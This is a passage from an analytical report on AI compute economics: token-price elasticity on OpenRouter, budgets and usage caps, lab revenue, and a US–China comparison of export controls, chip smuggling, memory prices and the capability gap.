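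Aubakirova and colleagues think the flat average hides large differences between customers. In their interpretation, companies keep paying for expensive models on important tasks, while hobbyists and developers of automated systems move to cheap ones. They also see some evidence that very cheap models lead people to use AI for more tasks, though they don't test whether price is the cause. A low price alone doesn't guarantee heavy use. Alibaba's small Qwen 2 7B model cost about a third as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but had less than a thousandth of its use.

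Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but they handled only about 25 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, down from 45 per cent in August. If most customers cared mainly about price, open models should have had a larger share, unless the benchmarks miss important differences in quality. Customers can also avoid a price rise by switching to a comparable open model. Even if hosting became 20 per cent more expensive, they would pay about 88 per cent less than they paid for the closed model before the rise.

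### Switching between models and growth of the market

When a model gets cheaper or a better one is released, people may switch to it from other models without using more AI overall. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tried to separate this switching from growth in total use by looking at daily use on OpenRouter around three model releases in early 2025.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, while use of competing models did not obviously change. Customers had mostly moved from one Anthropic model to the next. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became more popular than several comparable models without visibly reducing their use, so Fradkin concludes that it expanded the market. Gemini 2.5 Pro also seemed to expand the market, but Google was offering it free and limiting how much each developer could use.

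This evidence is only suggestive, because other events around the time of a release may have affected usage. A new model may also have drawn customers to OpenRouter who were already using AI elsewhere, which would increase use of the marketplace without increasing total AI use.

Between January and April 2025, OpenRouter's daily use grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens, while daily spending grew from about $85,000 to over $200,000, so spending per token roughly halved. Fradkin valued all tokens at April 2025 prices, so price cuts can't explain the fall. Customers must have shifted towards cheaper models or towards requests with more input text, which costs less than output. Rapid growth in token counts can therefore overstate how much more customers are willing to spend.

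### Why OpenRouter's customers aren't typical

OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). Its customers are disproportionately developers and experienced users. Fradkin notes that OpenRouter's data exclude direct use of ChatGPT and popular programming tools such as Cursor, and that much of its traffic comes from programming and from apps in which users talk to fictional characters.

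OpenRouter's customers probably switch between models more readily than most AI customers. Borri and colleagues find that 70 per cent of OpenRouter accounts use models from at least two providers, and the average account has used more than five models. By contrast, just over half of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' Microsoft Azure data use only one model in a given month. Most firms that use several still send more than 90 per cent of their requests to one. An office worker with a company subscription may never see a token price.

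The elasticity of 1.11 is therefore probably too high for a typical provider. The bias in total demand is harder to judge, because OpenRouter's customers include both hobbyists, who may stop when prices rise, and companies whose products can't work without a model.

### What happened to online reviews when AI became cheaper

A sudden price cut should test demand better than differences between models do. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for the effects of such cuts on Trustpilot, where customers review businesses. They expected cheaper or better models to make fake reviews easier to produce.

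Lerman and colleagues took 13.8 million reviews written in 2023 and 2024 and selected those from the seven days before and after each of ten OpenAI announcements. On four dates OpenAI only cut prices, on four it only released new models, and on two it did both. The new models were generally cheaper or more efficient than their predecessors.

Lerman and colleagues then compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed purchase or experience, with unverified ones, which are easier to fake. Events that affected all reviewers, such as a holiday, should have changed both kinds, so a change in unverified reviews alone could be a sign of AI use.

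After the announcements, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified reviews. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies were using AI to attack competitors. By type of announcement, they found clear effects only for new models. Price cuts alone had little effect, as did the two dates that combined cuts and releases.

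The effects of capability and price are hard to separate here, although this looks like evidence that capability matters more. When a new model is also cheaper, its effect can't be attributed to capability alone. The price cuts should be a cleaner test, because customers got the same model for less money. But the only price cut that had a significant effect on ratings when analysed separately was on 1 March 2023. OpenAI first let developers build products on the model behind ChatGPT that same day, so it wasn't purely a price cut.

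Fake reviews are also so cheap to write that a price cut hardly matters. The average Trustpilot review has 33 words, or about 45 tokens. With a 200-token prompt for each, a thousand such reviews would have cost about $1.70 using OpenAI's GPT-4o before its August 2024 price cut and about 95 cents afterwards. Someone willing to pay for fake reviews would probably not change their plans to save 75 cents. A company whose AI agents use billions of tokens might respond differently.

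Lerman and colleagues also couldn't tell which reviews AI had written, so it is uncertain whether they detected AI use at all. They expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another more, but neither the similarity of reviews nor their total number changed significantly. Changes in how Trustpilot removes suspicious reviews could explain part of the result, although they think this less likely because the effects were brief and concentrated among certain companies.

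### Budgets and usage limits

A company's spending on AI depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price of each one. AI agents use many tokens because they work through a task in several steps and often reread earlier text at each step. Borri and colleagues find that agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens grew from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026, while the price paid per agent token fell. They think the fall in price reflects greater use of caching and cheaper models, as companies struggle with rapidly growing AI budgets.

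A company that caps its AI budget has to buy 17 per cent fewer tokens after a 20 per cent price rise, unless it changes how it uses them. If it moves a fifth of its tokens to a model that costs a tenth as much, its bill falls by 18 per cent at the old prices, so it can buy as many tokens as before at the new prices and stay within its budget. Some of its results may be worse.

Providers can also limit use without changing their prices. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub offer plans with token budgets or spending limits. If a $20 subscription includes 10 million tokens a month, reducing the allowance to 8.3 million raises the cost per token by 20 per cent for a subscriber who uses all of it, but doesn't affect one who uses only half.

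Usage caps rationed compute for Claude Code users in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI's cuts to Sora had a similar effect. These customers might have paid more to continue, so the limits aren't evidence that price was holding them back.

Usage limits also make the demand estimates less reliable. If a provider has no spare capacity, a lower price can't increase the number of tokens it processes, even if many more customers want to use the service. An analyst who looked only at prices and token counts would wrongly conclude that customers didn't care about price.

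### Why some firms don't use AI

Token data cover only people who already use AI, so finding out why a firm has not started requires asking it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) report in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that when the US Census Bureau surveyed American businesses in late 2023 and early 2024, the most common reason they gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business. About 5 per cent of businesses were using AI by the end of that period.

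This suggests that cost wasn't the main obstacle, but it doesn't rule cost out. A small firm that says AI doesn't apply to its work may mean that no product is useful enough yet to justify the expense. The survey also predates the widespread use of agents, and firms that saw no use for AI then may have found one since.

Firms need more than access to a model. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* explains that early adopters of a general-purpose technology have to redesign their organisations and train their workers, which can reduce measured productivity at first. In most industries, the applications that turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy", according to a later version of Demirer and colleagues' paper quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*.

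These other costs reduce the effect of hardware prices. If a firm budgets $200,000 for training and new software and $50,000 for tokens, a 20 per cent rise in token prices makes the whole project only 4 per cent more expensive. The effect will grow if agents do more of the work and tokens take up a larger share of the budget.

Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on AI through developers' tools grew from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. The average price per token on OpenRouter was roughly constant that year, so if prices elsewhere behaved similarly, most of the increase came from greater use.

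### Adoption revenue as a source of money for research

Slower adoption could slow AI progress by leaving labs with less money for new models. But higher hardware prices don't necessarily reduce a lab's revenue, because customers may pay more in total even if they use fewer tokens.

The table continues the example of the operator that charged $2.50 for tokens that cost $1 to produce. It assumes an elasticity of 1.11 when one provider raises its price alone, and the invented 0.2 when all providers do. The delay assumes that the lab pays for new hardware only from its gross profit and would otherwise triple its compute each year.

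| Response to a 20 per cent rise in hardware prices | Tokens sold | Gross profit | Hardware that the profit buys | Delay in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps its price | unchanged | down 12 per cent | down 26 per cent | over 3 months |
| The provider alone charges 17 per cent more | down 16 per cent | down 2 per cent | down 18 per cent | about 2 months |
| All providers charge 17 per cent more | down 3 per cent | up 13 per cent | down 6 per cent | under 3 weeks |

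In this example, the lab loses the most research money when it absorbs the higher hardware cost instead of raising prices. Adoption doesn't slow, but the lab earns less on every token and each new server costs more. If all labs pass on the cost, customers pay for most of it and the lab's research budget buys almost as much hardware as before. The figures depend heavily on the elasticities, and a lab with a distinctive model may lose fewer customers than one of many companies hosting the same open model.

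A fall in use also frees accelerators for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute equally between customers and research in 2025. A lab with that split could increase its research compute by 16 per cent if customers used 16 per cent fewer tokens. Slower adoption might speed up research for a while, until the lost revenue forced the lab to buy fewer new chips.

Most frontier labs also rely on investors, who care about future revenue. Borri and colleagues compared weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter with American share prices. Their estimates imply that when use grew one standard deviation faster than usual, share prices rose by about 2.9 per cent for the fifth of companies most exposed to AI and fell by about 3.4 per cent for the least exposed fifth, after accounting for the overall market. They estimated each company's exposure from only 13 weeks of data, so chance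 probably exaggerates these differences. Some companies gained and others lost, so the results don't show that slower adoption would make investors less willing to fund AI in general.

OpenAI struggled to raise money in late 2026 after its revenue stalled, which is more direct evidence that revenue affects financing. However, there is no sign that high prices drove its customers away, since its effective token prices had fallen by 38 per cent in August and early September. If total demand has an elasticity of 0.2 and doesn't grow for other reasons, a price cut of that size by every lab would increase use by about 10 per cent and reduce revenue by about 32 per cent. Competition that makes AI cheaper for users could therefore leave labs with less money for their next models.

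## Comparing the United States and China on costs, compute and progress

A lab that can afford less hardware falls behind its own plans, but whether it falls behind its competitors depends on what they pay. Much of the political argument about data centre costs is about competitors in China.

### The race argument and three kinds of cost rise

In The Daily Upside's *Nvidia H200 Exports Boost Odds of a World*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, calls compute America's main advantage over China, which he says has more electricity and engineers. He was objecting to chip exports, but the same reasoning applies to costs at home, because anything that makes American data centres more expensive weakens that advantage. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, is also concerned about adoption, and expects Chinese cloud companies with Nvidia chips to compete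 abroad with American providers. CSIS argues that data centres support America's exports of software, cloud computing and other services, which it considers the country's real strength in economic competition with China.

The argument is strongest if the American lead is short. If Chinese models are four months behind, a cost rise that delays only American labs by two months halves the lead.

The effect on the lead depends on who pays the higher price. The table below is a worked example in which compute becomes 20 per cent more expensive. It assumes that compute would otherwise triple each year in both countries, and that each month of delay in compute delays progress by a month. The price elasticity is 1 unless stated otherwise.

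| Who pays 20 per cent more | American delay | Chinese delay | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only American buyers (a tariff) | 2 months | none | 2 months shorter |
| Both, with the same response | 2 months | 2 months | unchanged |
| Both, but the American elasticity is 0.5 | 1 month | 2 months | 1 month longer |
| Only Chinese buyers (export controls) | none | 2 months | 2 months longer |

An American tariff would probably shorten the lead by less than this, because companies can put servers in other countries. A ban on new data centres in the United States would have a similar effect, though moving whole sites abroad takes longer than redirecting servers. Export controls also keep Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips that American buyers give up.

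Higher memory prices affect both countries, but Chinese labs probably have less money to cover them. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A lab that can't raise its budget has an elasticity of 1, while a richer lab can still buy more of the compute it planned. Some Chinese buyers do have money. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have large businesses outside AI, and ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

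The same rise in memory prices increases the cost of compute more when the hardware is less efficient. Suppose an American buyer gets a unit of compute from one accelerator that costs $100, including $25 of memory. A Chinese buyer needs two weaker accelerators, which cost $125 together, including $50 of memory. If memory becomes 50 per cent more expensive, the American buyer pays 12.5 per cent more and the Chinese buyer pays 20 per cent more.

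A country whose compute grows more slowly also takes longer to make up a given loss. Making up a 17 per cent cut takes two months if compute triples each year, but more than three months if it only doubles.

### Chinese compute under export controls

Chinese labs have faced expensive and scarce compute for longer than anyone else. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of AI chips to China based on how fast they calculate and exchange data. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections to other chips. BIS restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia switched to the H20, which calculated about 15 per cent as fast as the H200 but had unusually fast memory.

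In their first year, the controls therefore did little to limit the arithmetic power of the chips Chinese labs could buy. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on H800s. The models' success is evidence that a lab can work around slower connections between chips, but not that it can do without powerful Nvidia chips.

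ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much compute China had obtained by the spring of 2026. It measures each chip in H100-equivalents, which are the chip's peak speed divided by an H100's.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
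| Capacity rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total of 2.8 million is about a seventh of the 20 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analysis reached the same figure based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Its author acknowledges that the two estimates could both be wrong in ways that happen to match.

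About half of this compute reached Chinese companies through smuggling or renting, but the amounts smuggled and rented are both very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records support the view that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts rented capacity between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

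Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of what the chips can do. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always deliver their advertised performance. The H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models, but it counts for much less in the total because its peak speed is lower.

Scarcity also raised prices. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters, according to CNA. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that this was a quote, not a confirmed sale. A university procurement result from the same month listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about 3.5 million yuan for eight, excluding the rest of the server. Outside China, rents for the older H100 rose by about half between January and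 August, so global demand seems to explain only part of the Chinese increase.

### Beijing's own limits on imports

The Chinese government has contributed to the shortage alongside American controls. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its rules in January. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies by May to buy up to 75,000 each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing. Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips and reportedly worries about hidden vulnerabilities in American ones.

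*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries came in August, although companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

Those 600,000 chips would increase ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute by about a fifth. If that compute triples each year, Beijing's refusal to let them in sets China back by about two months of growth. Chinese officials may consider this delay acceptable for the sake of building up the domestic chip industry. Export controls are therefore not a clean natural experiment, since the Chinese government chose part of the scarcity itself.

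The size of the stockpile is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200-generation products to China for the quarter to late October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. That would be only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, so either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other periods or the figure for Hong Kong is too high. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping these products to China and gave no reason.

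In the same month BIS moved to restrict rented compute, which its earlier guidance had left outside the controls. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers and data centre operators need a licence to give Chinese-owned companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's speed. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Companies that already provide more have 90 days to obtain a licence.

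If Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity, their compute would fall by about 36 per cent on ChinaTalk's central estimate, equivalent to nearly five months of growth. They will probably lose less, because some providers may get licences and others may evade the rule.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements of the gap compare open models with closed ones. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so this is a rough proxy for comparing China with the United States.

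Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a gap of three months and about 7 points, but the scores are too imprecise for this change to show that the gap is growing. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 with a range of 148 to 159, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 158.2 with a range of 155 to 166. Kimi K2.6 also scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, so judging by open models alone doesn't necessarily understate what Chinese labs can do.

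In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined hacking skills. Models attempted 70 short tasks, five times each, and several simulated attacks on computer networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In the simulated attacks, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind, so the gap seemed to be closing while export controls were in force.

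AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because they are few and have no active defenders. It also says its set-up may slightly underestimate the open models. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

Newer results suggest a wider gap. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. A joint British and American test found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The test included 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser.

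Public benchmarks may also understate the gap, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compares them with private benchmarks whose questions developers can't see beforehand. On that basis, Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap would be nearer eight months. But the private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse.

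### Whether scarcity slowed China

A gap of four to eight months is small compared with the difference in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If compute triples each year, China's would take about 22 months to grow sevenfold and reach the American level. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of rented capacity reduces this to about 17 months.

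Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule predicts a gap of that length if Chinese labs had to discover every algorithm themselves. If they could copy American algorithms immediately, only their smaller training runs would hold them back, and the predicted gap would be about 9 to 11 months. The measured gap is shorter than either prediction, though national totals are a rough guide because they include chips that don't belong to AI labs.

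One explanation is that Chinese labs learned to use compute more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* describes their response to the controls as a combination of permitted chips, models that need less compute, and better software. Epoch AI's data give some support for this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored only 2 points lower on the index, with about a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that would account for a factor of about 1.7 of the compute difference over that period, leaving a factor of nearly 7 unexplained.

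Low training compute doesn't prove that scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient. They might have developed the same methods with plentiful chips and used those methods in larger training runs. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about the same training compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and came out two weeks later, but scored 5 points lower. This is only weak evidence that Chinese labs are more efficient, because the plausible ranges of the two scores overlap.

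Another explanation is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The lab still needs chips, but it avoids much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developers paid for. *The Decoder* mentions distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on hacking. A distilled model can do well on the kinds of questions it was trained on, and worse on skills that rarely appear in the stronger model's answers to customers. The larger gap on private benchmarks fits this explanation, but it would also fit training aimed specifically at public tests.

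If Chinese labs mostly follow American models, an American tariff that delays those models also delays the Chinese copies, so the American lead hardly shrinks. Export controls also look ineffective while Chinese labs can learn from American models' answers, even if the controls greatly reduce those labs' ability to get ahead on their own.

The other reading is that Chinese labs would have caught up without the controls. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said in December 2025 that leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia chips for training, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025). The H200 was then much better for training than any Chinese chip. If better software had fully made up for the shortage, companies would have had little reason to seek H200s at three times the old price.

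Suppose, for illustration, that the controls halved China's compute. If Chinese labs copied algorithms immediately, they would be about four months behind as a result, which is the entire gap on Epoch AI's index. Without copying, they would be nearly eight months behind. Chinese labs may therefore have economised well enough to stay close, and still might have drawn level if they had had more chips. Nobody knows how much compute China would have had without the controls, so the measured gap can't show whether they would have drawn level.

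The new limit on rented compute could provide a better test in 2027, because it may remove a lot of capacity within a few months. If Chinese models then fall further behind on private benchmarks, a shortage of compute is probably slowing them down. The test would be imperfect if American labs made their models harder to copy in the same months, or if Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong.

### Memory prices in China

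In July 2026, a South Korean securities analyst argued that high memory prices could make it harder for China to expand its use of AI (Wang, 2026, *High memory prices could slow China's AI push, analyst says*). Wang adds that Washington has not named high memory prices as a policy tool. The memory shortage came mainly from demand for AI servers, so any advantage to the United States is a side effect.

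Orders for 2027 are partly consistent with the analyst's argument. Chinese cloud companies are cutting their planned purchases of solid-state drives by more than North American companies are adding, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts*. The newspaper's industry sources blame full warehouses and the difficulty of getting GPUs, and don't mention price. Chinese companies also reduced some of their additional orders for server memory, and North American companies bought that memory instead. Richer buyers outbidding poorer ones could explain this pattern, but so could a GPU shortage, because companies that can't get GPUs don't need the memory to go with them.

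China also has its own large memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Its share of world revenue from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, rose from 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10 per cent a year later. These figures are from Counterpoint Research, an independent firm, as reported by the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* in *China's chip rise reshapes ties with South Korea amid competition and interdependence*. Counterpoint thinks CXMT's monthly capacity could grow by nearly a third in 2027.

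CXMT benefits from high memory prices. It raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.7 billion) when it listed its shares in July, and Apple reportedly asked the White House for permission to use CXMT's chips, according to Herald Business' *US firms eye Chinese memory chips as prices soar*. A memory shortage that makes Chinese data centres more expensive in 2026 may therefore help China produce more of its own memory later.

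This doesn't yet help much with accelerators, because as of July CXMT was not producing the high-bandwidth memory they need. For Chinese accelerators, access to that memory matters more than its price. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

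Ordinary memory may also become cheaper before the shortage has much effect on adoption. The bank BNP Paribas expects supply to come close to demand by the middle of 2027. Micron expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, but it sells memory and has an interest in customers expecting shortages.

### Whether slower building would be good

Doshi's and Fist's concerns imply that the United States should avoid anything that slows its own construction. The comparison with China supports this view less than the size of the American advantage suggests. If about seven times as much compute gives the United States a lead of only four to eight months, a small change in compute should change the lead by weeks. A 25 per cent chip tariff without exemptions would delay American companies by about three weeks, and the lead would shrink by less than that if Chinese labs copy American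 models.

The worry applies more to adoption abroad, because foreign customers can't make up for a lack of data centres by copying. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The same attack cost $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. If American compute becomes more expensive while Chinese models stay cheap and free to download, some customers will switch, regardless of which country has the best model.

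People who favour slower building argue that it gives researchers, companies and governments more time to make AI safe, and that labs take fewer risks when they are less afraid of falling behind. For example, AISI says that while a dangerous hacking ability exists only in closed models, defenders can use those models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same ability and no safeguards. In AISI's tests, defenders had four to seven months to do this.

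That window depends on the gap between closed and open models, which doesn't necessarily widen when building slows. A memory shortage that delays all labs equally leaves the gap unchanged, though both kinds of model arrive later. An American tariff could narrow the gap, while export controls could widen it. The need for preparation time is therefore a better argument for controls on rivals than for higher costs at home.

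Higher costs alone are also unlikely to make the race less intense, since labs in Jensen and colleagues' model have the same reason to spend after a price rise that affects them all as they did before. Governments that wanted to slow down together would need an agreement and a way to check that the other side was keeping it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking AI chips now and, if politics allows, concentrate them in fewer data centres, so that fewer countries and operators would have to take part in inspections. CSIS expects expensive hardware to drive out smaller buyers, which could help to concentrate chips. But scarcity also makes smuggling profitable, and inspectors can't count chips they can't find. The November rule on rented compute may help a little, because foreign data centres are expected to check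 who their customers are under it.

Slower building also doesn't guarantee that labs will use the time for safety. Safety experiments need accelerators too, and a lab under competitive pressure may cut those experiments before it cuts its next model or its service to paying customers.
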